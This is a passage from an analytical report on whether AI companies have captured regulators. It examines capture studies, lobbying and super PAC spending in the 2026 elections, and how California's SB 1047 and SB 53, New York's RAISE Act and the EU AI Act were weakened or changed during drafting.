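Experts told Wei and colleagues that developers took advantage of how little officials know about their models by withholding information, for example about training data, and publicizing only responsible uses of AI. Companies had also paid for technical staff in congressional offices. A former staffer thought that extra expertise there made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could mean fewer badly designed rules or fewer strict ones.

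In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. They examined public comments, the written responses that US agencies invite before they make rules. From 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, they kept 2,664 after removing those shorter than two pages, near-identical campaign letters and unreadable files. They used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

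Comments from businesses had fewer citations than those from every other kind of organization. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case.

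About 42% of the research that commenters cited had not yet been peer reviewed, with no clear difference between types of commenter. Commenters of all types also commonly cited their own work. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups, the largest category.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through information. That is a fair conclusion about volume, but citations are a poor measure of a company's information advantage. A developer can describe unpublished test results that nobody else has, or leave out an alarming result, without adding a citation. The business category also covers companies of every kind, so it doesn't show how AI developers in particular behave.

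Tran and colleagues could not measure how agencies use the evidence, because many of the 40 requests have not led to a rule. They cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules on all subjects, issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. Tran and colleagues also review research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Commenters who supply the most evidence may therefore not have the most influence on the text.

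### Counting tactics in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest catalog of tactics. It lists 27 "mechanisms of capture", from lobbying and bribery to hype, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and "elusion of law", in which companies broke laws or interpreted them in contentious ways. Nearly half of the articles contained an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

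The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* wrongly describes all 100 articles as coverage of four events: the negotiations over the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The researchers selected only 75 for covering those events. The other 25 were a random sample of articles they had shared with each other in a private forum.

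To choose the 75 articles, Birhane and colleagues searched Google News for the months around the events and got 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles, because an earlier study had rated Reuters the most reliable source, and only those with words such as "Google", "summit" or "antitrust" in the title. That left 683 articles. They narrowed these to 181 by reading the titles, then drew 75 at random, divided among the periods.

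Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum and 3% of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. These differences probably reflect how the articles were chosen. The researchers had shared stories that interested them, while the Reuters search looked for "antitrust" in titles but not "lobby".

Two people labeled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. For example, one of them had labeled a partnership between Mistral and a German defense company as economic coercion of the government, and they removed that label. Discussion catches mistakes like this, but they agreed so little at first that another team could easily have arrived at a different total.

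Even a perfect count would show only which tactics journalists report. A public complaint about red tape gets into the news whether or not any official listens, but if lobbyists get a clause removed from a bill in a private meeting, it may never be reported. The most effective tactics could therefore have the lowest counts. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, though their title is worded less carefully.

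### Comparing the studies

Many of the 249 instances would fail the two-part test for capture. Birhane and colleagues' scheme would count Anthropic's downloading of pirated books as disregarding existing law, but Anthropic wasn't influencing a policymaker by doing so. Tran and colleagues address a narrower idea, control over regulators through the volume and complexity of information. Yew and Judge study how a technology affects regulation, whatever its developer intended. Wei and colleagues' experts can therefore say that US policy was mostly not captured, and Birhane and colleagues can find "capture" in 89 of 100 articles, without either group being wrong about the facts.

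Both the interviews and the news study indicate that companies put a lot of effort into framing the debate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Birhane and colleagues based their list partly on earlier research, including the interview study, and because framing is the easiest kind of influence to see.

Suppose a chief executive tells a senator over dinner that a testing requirement would give China the lead in AI, and the senator removes it from her bill. Wei and colleagues would learn of this only if one of the experts they interviewed had heard about it, and Birhane and colleagues only if Reuters had reported it. Tran and colleagues would miss it, because nobody filed a comment. Yew and Judge might find the same argument in one of the company's letters. None of them could tell whether the senator would have removed the requirement anyway, perhaps because she lacked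 the votes. Her draft from the day before the dinner and a record of what else she heard that week would help, but legislators rarely publish either.

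## What AI companies spend on lobbying and elections

US companies must disclose much of what they spend on federal lobbying, and super PACs must report their donors and spending, though a private dinner with a senator may leave no public record. The filings show that AI developers have sharply increased their spending on both lobbying and elections, but contain little information about what they got in return.

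### Lobbying totals

Large technology companies spend far more on lobbying in Washington than companies that mainly develop AI models. The figures below come from two Issue One analyses of federal filings, *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

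| Company | All of 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |

These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, and much of Meta's spending went on matters such as child safety rather than AI models. The totals are also small for companies of this size. Meta, for example, spent less on lobbying in 2025 than it made in four hours' profit.

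Nvidia spent nearly eight times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024, and OpenAI spent about 70% more, while Meta's spending rose by about 8%. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta still spent more than any other large technology company in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

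The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. Double counting might explain the gap, because a company's total must include its payments to outside lobbying firms, which also report those payments themselves.

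Broader counts are much larger. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. A lobbyist for a hospital chain who raised AI once would count the same as one who worked for OpenAI all year.

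Figures in the EU's Transparency Register are imprecise because companies usually declare their annual lobbying costs as a range. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used the register in 2025 to estimate that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on EU lobbying. Meta spent the most, about €10 million.

### What lobbying filings leave out

US law counts people as lobbyists only if they contact officials more than once for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, 2025) sets out this test and reporting rules that leave several gaps. A chief executive who flies to Washington to meet senators will usually not be named, although the company must report the cost of the trip. Companies can leave out the cost of placing advertisements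 that urge citizens to contact their representatives. They may instead choose to report under tax-law definitions, which cover such campaigns as well as state lobbying, so two companies that do the same things can report different totals.

The most important gap for enforcement is that the definition of an official excludes most career civil servants. It covers members of Congress, their staff, the White House and political appointees. If a developer's engineers spent a week persuading career staff at a federal agency that its safety tests were adequate, those conversations wouldn't count as lobbying contacts.

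A company must describe the provisions it lobbied on in its filings, but it need not say which legislators it met or what it asked them to change. Issue One reports that Meta tried to add complete legal immunity from child-safety and privacy claims to a Senate bill on children's online safety. Meta could describe the topic in its filing without revealing that request, even though immunity could be worth more to it than everything it spends on lobbying.

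Federal filings also miss most of the lobbying over state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Technology companies involved in AI and cryptocurrency spent $39 million to influence California lawmakers and policy in 2025, according to *Tech Giants are Spending more than Ever to Shape California Politics* (Kimelman, 2026). That is more than half of the $71 million that eight of the largest technology companies spent on federal lobbying that year, though the two figures cover different companies.

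### The crypto model and the two AI networks

The AI industry modeled its election campaign on one that cryptocurrency companies ran in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the crypto companies' super PAC, Fairshake, raised a large fund to support friendly candidates in both parties and attack those who wanted strict crypto rules. Its best-known target was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Fairshake's network spent about $40 million on his race, and he lost. In 2025 Congress passed a law that the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to currencies such as the dollar. Brown's defeat may have frightened other legislators, but President Trump had also promised friendlier rules, so the law might have passed anyway.

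Leading the Future, the first large network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors.

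Public First, which Anthropic backs, started a few months after Leading the Future and favors stronger AI safeguards. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Public First supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy PAC and Republicans through Defending Our Values PAC.

Both networks are forms of corporate influence. Public First's goals are closer to those of safety advocates, but Anthropic is one of the companies the laws would bind. Either network's success would count as regulatory capture only if the resulting policy harmed the public.

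Companies have traditionally spent far more on lobbying than on campaign donations, but some AI companies now spend more on donations. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network, which was more than six times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits before the 2026 midterms.

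Issue One reports that Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two of its own committees, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) describes Meta-funded super PACs that aim to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and another, supported by both Meta and Google, that is involved in California legislative races. A company could use similar committees to influence the elections of the attorneys general who enforce SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

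### Donors that filings don't reveal

Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PAC's own filings showed much less. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports $50.8 million by the end of 2025, and the super PAC raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The remaining $64 million or so may be pledges, or money given to affiliates that don't report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

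Estimates for the whole industry also vary. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted more than $237 million raised by 17 committees by June. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, cites a count of $107 million two months later for AI-focused committees in federal races. The larger count draws on tax filings and other public sources as well as FEC records, so it can include committees that the FEC records miss.

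Nonprofits can usually keep their donors' names secret, which makes the original source of election money harder to trace. The nonprofit Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The super PAC had to disclose the nonprofit as the donor, but not the nonprofit's own donors. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Even if the nonprofit complied, the gift could pay for its other work and free up other money for campaigns.

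A donor can also hide behind a newly created company. If an investor sets up a company in March and the company gives a super PAC $5 million in April, the filing may show only an unfamiliar company name. US law forbids giving in someone else's name, but an investigator has to show that the company merely passed on the investor's money. Complaints go to the FEC, which needs four votes from its six seats to act. No party may hold more than three of those seats, so either party's members can block a case.

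Voters may not realize that an advertisement has anything to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs spent more than $2.8 million to support at least seven congressional candidates in Texas. The groups had generic names, and their advertisements didn't mention AI.

### The 2026 results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, about a third of it on one Democratic primary in New York, according to Stan. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) covers $250 million of spending by AI and crypto super PACs together. The candidates they backed in safe races all won, but in competitive races, where money was most likely to affect the result, most of their spending went to candidates who lost.

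Their most expensive competitive general election was the South Carolina Senate race, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

The networks mostly avoided races like this. Sledge calculated in late October that 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, while $50.7 million had gone to primaries. The South Carolina money alone was about 6% of the final $79 million, so the share varies with the date and the definition of a contested race, but it was small by any count. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

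A loss in South Carolina doesn't show that AI money hurts a candidate. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, and that most Republicans supported by either AI network lost in the closest races. Many of them would probably have lost even without the money.

### How much the New York primary cost

In June 2026 the two networks took opposite sides in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First supported him. He came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

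Published totals for AI spending on this primary range from $21.3 million to more than $29 million, mainly because they include different groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives one of these totals.

| Total | Source | Whose spending it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Sledge | The two networks |
| About $23 million | Stan and WYSU | The two networks: $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him |
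| $27 million | Rogelberg | Leading the Future and all the AI safety super PACs |
| More than $29 million | WYSU | All AI and technology groups |

Two smaller groups account for most of the difference between $23 million and $27 million. You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto investor Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million to support Bores. Guardrails Alliance, a group funded by technology workers, spent $285,000, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, which lists individual payments from the filings. Adding these to Public First's $15 million gives $18.6 million, close to the $19 million in Rogelberg's article. The headline's "proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore includes more than $3 million from groups outside both networks.

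The difference between $21.3 million and $23 million is harder to explain. The itemized list includes six digital advertising purchases of exactly $294,142 each by Jobs and Democracy PAC between June 15 and 17. These could be six separate purchases, or one purchase listed repeatedly because the committee amended its reports. Counting them as one would cut the total by nearly $1.5 million. *About This Tracker* says Transformer's count replaces an old filing whenever a committee amends it, but other counts may not.

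A reasonable estimate of the spending is $8 million against Bores and $17 million to $19 million for him. WYSU's highest figure probably includes money from other technology donors. After his defeat, Bores said his opponents in the industry had spent over $10 million, which is more than the filings show for Leading the Future.

### What a losing campaign can still achieve

Bores lost in New York, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Lasher, was no friendlier to the group. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI policies as Bores. He told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. The attacks on Bores may not have decided the race. Forecasters expected Lasher to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him.

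The attack may have been meant to warn other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target. As in Dal Bó and Di Tella's model, a threat can work without being carried out, so a count of wins and losses will miss legislators who drop a bill in response.

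In New York, other groups spent about two dollars supporting Bores for every dollar Leading the Future spent against him. But Leading the Future did not target Lasher, who had backed the same law without leading the campaign for it. An ambitious legislator could conclude that voting for an AI safety law is safe but writing one is risky. That would matter a lot, because a bill without a determined author rarely passes.

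Other legislators can't count on the protection that Bores had. At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million in total, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million. Public First Action may have had more, but defending even a few candidates at $15 million each would have been very difficult. Leading the Future can also use its remaining $20 million to threaten candidates in the next election.

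Spending on safe seats may buy access, though it makes little sense as a way to change who sits in Congress. Members in safe seats often stay for decades and end up leading important committees. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, congressional offices offered donors meetings with more senior people. An office might respond even better to a group that had just spent $500,000 to support its member, but nobody has tested this for super PACs.

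### Have legislators changed their positions?

There is no direct evidence that this spending changed legislators' positions. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills by October 2026, and about half aimed to reduce harm from the technology, according to a count that Project On Government Oversight cites. The threat of this spending clearly didn't stop them from introducing bills. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and the count doesn't show how many were serious or how many other legislators decided not to write one.

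Congress had passed no general AI safety law by the election, but that is not clear evidence of Leading the Future's success, because Congress was deadlocked before the network existed. Leading the Future also needs Congress to pass a law to get the national override it wants. That would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, so it would need support from both parties.

There is better evidence that the spending made AI regulation more prominent, at least in New York. WYSU reports that the advertisements seemed mainly to raise Bores's profile in a crowded field, and Lasher criticized the companies in his victory speech. An early attack advertisement also publicized the RAISE Act, which many voters had presumably never heard of.

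Outside New York, the evidence is weaker. In polling by Blue Rose Research, AI rose in importance more than any other issue but ranked 29th of 39. A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, and in November voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but worry about electricity bills and anger about data centers and jobs would have made it a bad year for the industry even without super PAC spending.

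The next Congress will allow a better test if it votes on overriding state AI laws. Researchers could then compare members' votes with what they said before Leading the Future began spending. Members who changed position after receiving its support, or after watching the attacks on Bores, would be worth investigating. The comparison should include members who received no support, because a change of party control or a serious AI accident could also change votes.

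## How penalties and duties changed as AI bills became law

Lobbying filings contain little about the changes companies requested, but a bill's successive drafts show what legislators changed. In California and New York, AI safety bills lost several of their strictest duties and largest penalties before becoming law. Some of those changes matched companies' published requests, others went further, and a few went against them.

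### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 became stricter before it was weakened. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for third-party audits starting in 2028. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

The following month Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. Among other changes, it wanted much less enforcement before any harm occurred and no new state division to oversee developers. In August Wiener dropped the division but kept a board, and he replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care.

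The June version of the bill would have let the attorney general seek a fine for any breach of its duties. The final version allowed a fine only if a model had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several, though not all, of Anthropic's proposals, which is unusually good evidence that a company changed a bill.

Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Most of the industry disagreed, and 165 companies and organizations registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

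In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the objection about size can't have been decisive by itself. He may have cared more about how heavy the duties were, since forcing the wrong company to publish a document does less damage than stopping it from releasing a model. He may also have been responding to the industry. The veto message doesn't settle this, because a governor who wanted to please technology companies would have had good reason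 to write the same thing.

### SB 53's maximum penalty

SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for only one kind of violation, though descriptions of the bill usually mention the cut without that limit. The draft that reached the Assembly committee in July 2025 left the amounts blank. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, lists the penalty tiers that Wiener then agreed to add. In September a single maximum replaced them.

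| Violation | Maximum in July 2025 | Maximum as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, and no fine for a first violation fixed within 30 days | $1 million |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, later times | $10 million | $1 million |

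The maximum fine for lesser violations rose tenfold or a hundredfold, and companies could no longer avoid a fine by fixing a minor violation. A coalition of trade groups that included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet complained in September that $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive. Courts must scale the fine to the severity of the violation, so the fine for a late document should be far below $1 million.

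The final law dropped the higher maximum penalty for repeat offenders, so a company that has already paid $1 million for knowingly endangering people faces the same maximum if it does so again. In the letters that the committee published, the coalition asked for a chance to correct violations and for enforcement only against "material failures", but not for a lower maximum penalty. The committee's September analysis nevertheless lists the cut among changes made to address opponents' concerns.

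### What the fine is for

As enacted, California's SB 53 penalizes a large developer only for missing documents or reports, false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework. The $1 million cap applies to these penalties, not to damages for harm that a model causes. A developer that had committed none of these violations would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model had killed 50 people, but it could still owe damages under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

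The San Francisco Public Press divided the cap by the 50 casualties in the law's definition of catastrophic risk and got $20,000 per life. This calculation wrongly treats the fine as compensation for deaths. One accident could also involve no violations or several, such as two broken promises in a framework and a missing report.

Under the final version of SB 1047, by contrast, the attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Its fines were much larger, but a company that skipped its safety tests might never have paid one if its model caused no such harm or threat. SB 53 allows only small fines, but they can apply to that company before anyone gets hurt, an advantage that a comparison of the two maximum fines misses.

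### What companies asked for in SB 53

The July and September analyses include letters from the trade coalition, so readers can compare its requests with the final text. The table covers the main changes except those to penalties and the definition of an incident.

| Provision | July 2025 | As enacted | Coalition's published request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Describe measures "in specific detail" | Describe how the company "approaches" each topic | Less detail |
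| Report on each new model | A new transparency report | An existing model card can serve as the report | Rely on model cards |
| False statements | All materially false or misleading ones | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable | Penalize only intentional or reckless ones |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general could change the definition | Department of Technology only makes recommendations | Limit the attorney general's authority |
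| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Don't define contractors as employees |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million | Base coverage on a model's risk, not a developer's size |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | No published request |
| Time to fix violations before a fine | 30 days for a first minor violation | None | At least 60 days |

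The changes in the first four rows gave the coalition much of what it wanted. In September it thanked legislators for requiring less detail in safety plans, which is fair evidence that they made this change in response to its complaint.

The last four rows are harder to read as industry victories. Legislators refused the 60-day correction period and kept a test based on the developer's size, although the coalition had argued that small developers such as China's DeepSeek could also build dangerous models. Raising the revenue threshold exempted more small developers. On whistleblowers, the coalition had suggested in its letter a separate legal term covering both employees and contractors, but legislators went further and dropped contractors altogether.

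The audit requirement may have been removed for several reasons. The coalition could not have objected to the audits in its July letter, because the committee had not yet added them, and its published September letter came after they were removed. The committee had noted concerns that there were too few qualified AI auditors, which was why it delayed the requirement until 2030. Companies may also have objected in private.

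Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press (2026) that the final changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked with TechNet. When the newsroom asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". Legislative officials later refused to release the correspondence, citing an exemption in the state's open-records law, the newsroom reported. The newsroom also found that Anthropic had spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill.

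Newsom's earlier veto could also explain most of the changes. Wiener had already lost one AI bill, so he had good reason to remove anything the governor might dislike. If Newsom disliked the removed parts because companies did, then the companies did influence the bill, but indirectly, and letters to Wiener would not show it.

### How incident reporting narrowed

The most damaging change to SB 53 may be in its definition of a critical safety incident. Under the July text, a developer would have had to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, a loss of control that damaged property, and the first time a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. In the enacted law, unauthorized access and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and reaching a threshold doesn't count.

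Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on March 1, and in November someone uses the stolen model in an attack that injures people. If the developer discovered the theft at once, the July text would have required a report by March 16. The enacted law requires no report until after the attack. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that whoever fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Under the enacted law, the state would learn of the theft too late to help prevent that.

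The coalition had asked legislators to remove "vague triggers" for reports. That request doesn't explain this change well, since a theft of weights is among the clearer events on the list. The old wording was too broad in one respect, because "unauthorized access" might include an employee opening a file without permission. Legislators could have fixed that by requiring reports only when outsiders copied or altered the weights.

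This amendment comes closer than the others to meeting the first half of the test for capture. SB 53's findings call for prompt reports so that authorities know about "ongoing and emerging risks", and requiring a report only after an injury works against that purpose. But no public document names the person who asked for the change, so the second half of the test is unproven, because we can't show that industry influence caused it.

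Legislators also softened the findings. In July the findings cited "growing evidence" that AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, but the enacted law cites only "concern". Legislators also removed a warning about the gap between what companies know and what the public knows. Because the law's stated purpose changed along with its rules, it is a less useful standard for judging the law.

### New York's private rewrite

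New York's RAISE Act changed after the legislature passed it. While a bill is awaiting her signature, the state's governor can send legislators proposed edits, called a redline. If they reach an agreement, she signs the original bill and the legislature passes the agreed changes in the new year as a chapter amendment. The negotiations are private, and legislators bargain from a weak position because the governor can veto the whole bill if the negotiations fail.

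New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its entire text with that of California's law. Lapowsky (2025) first reported the proposal in the AI news publication Transformer, citing two people who had seen the redline. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, described the same document. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* confirmed the proposal through its own sources.

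The table compares the bill the legislature passed, Hochul's offer and the final law. The last column draws on *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's offer, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million for any violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
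| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as the offer |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What counts as an incident | Events showing an increased risk of harm | Mostly events that have caused harm | Mostly events that have caused harm |

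Dropping the ban on release weakened the bill most, because nothing in the final law replaced it. A developer must still publish its safety plan and summarize its test results, but it can release a model that fails the tests if its own framework allows that.

The new revenue threshold exempts companies with few sales, even if they have raised billions of dollars from investors. The amendments also removed a rule for distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model. The New York State Senate's text of the original bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. One of Lapowsky's sources said the bill would have covered companies like DeepSeek through this rule.

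New York's legislators won back more than the table shows. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) credits them with the shorter deadline, the requirement to describe safety measures in detail and the new oversight office. That office can write rules that require further reports and publications, so the law could become stricter without another vote. California's legislators, by contrast, took away their attorney general's power to update the law.

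The amendments also postponed the act's start date to January 1, 2027. The original date was March 19, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York had to set up and staff an office, which is a reasonable explanation for some of the delay, but developers faced no penalties under the act for more than nine months.

### Who wanted the New York changes

AI companies had urged New York to follow California more closely, Axios reported. A representative of Tech:NYC, the local technology trade group, told *The New York Times* that the group wanted the same thing. Yet Lapowsky's sources said the governor's redline went beyond what Tech:NYC had sought. In talks with legislators, the group had indicated that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources are right, Tech:NYC's requests can't explain the whole rewrite. National companies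 may have asked for more, or Hochul's staff may have found it easier to copy a complete law than to edit one.

Both sides helped raise money for Hochul while the bill was on her desk. The investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her. Alex Bores, one of the bill's authors, co-hosted another in October that raised nearly $250,000. Dayen's sources suggested that she had delayed her decision so that she could collect as much as possible from each side. Her spokesperson said that donations "have no impact on government decisions". Without the totals from the other events, it is unclear which side raised more.

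Advertising added to the pressure. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York, according to Lapowsky. Leading the Future released its first advertisement attacking Bores in the same week as the redline, more than six months before the primary, which he lost. One source who had seen the redline thought the super PAC had scared Hochul, but called this a "gut reaction".

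Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the state senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community". He also said Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and would not accept his arguments. His account is useful because he took part in the negotiations, but he could describe only the pressure he felt himself and did not know why the governor had made her decision.

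Hochul gave a reason for the changes when she signed the bill on December 19. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she criticized broad duties "without adequate specificity". That could justify new definitions, since some of the original ones were loose. It doesn't explain the smaller fines, because a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million one.

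She may also have wanted to protect the law from the federal government. In the week of her redline, President Trump was promising an executive order to establish a single national rulebook for AI, and a New York law that matched California's would be harder to attack as part of a patchwork of state laws. Public opinion is a less likely explanation. The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favor of the bill, and cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers supported it.

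### The European Union

In Europe, the rules for general-purpose models became stricter, then weaker, but the final rules were stricter than the first draft. That draft of the AI Act, which the European Commission published in April 2021, had no specific duties for such models. *Time* magazine later reported that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for binding duties on developers of what it called foundation models.

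France, Germany and Italy had pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The agreement reached that December kept binding duties but reserved the main safety duties for the most advanced models. It was weaker than the Parliament's text, which was a concession to the three governments and the companies that agreed with them, but it still included rules that the first draft had not, a defeat for anyone who had wanted none.

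The next large change came in 2026, when amendments delayed the start of the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the amendments moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's main duties. The Commission at first refused, then proposed a delay in November. The companies got a delay of 16 months for most high-risk systems and 12 months for the rest, but not the postponement they had also requested for general-purpose models.

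The Commission also had a practical reason for delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, which made compliance harder, and several governments had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. But standards bodies include many industry representatives, so slow work there can help justify a delay that companies already want.

Delaying the high-risk rules can permanently exempt some systems. The rules generally do not cover systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply, while one that launches the same tool two months later would.

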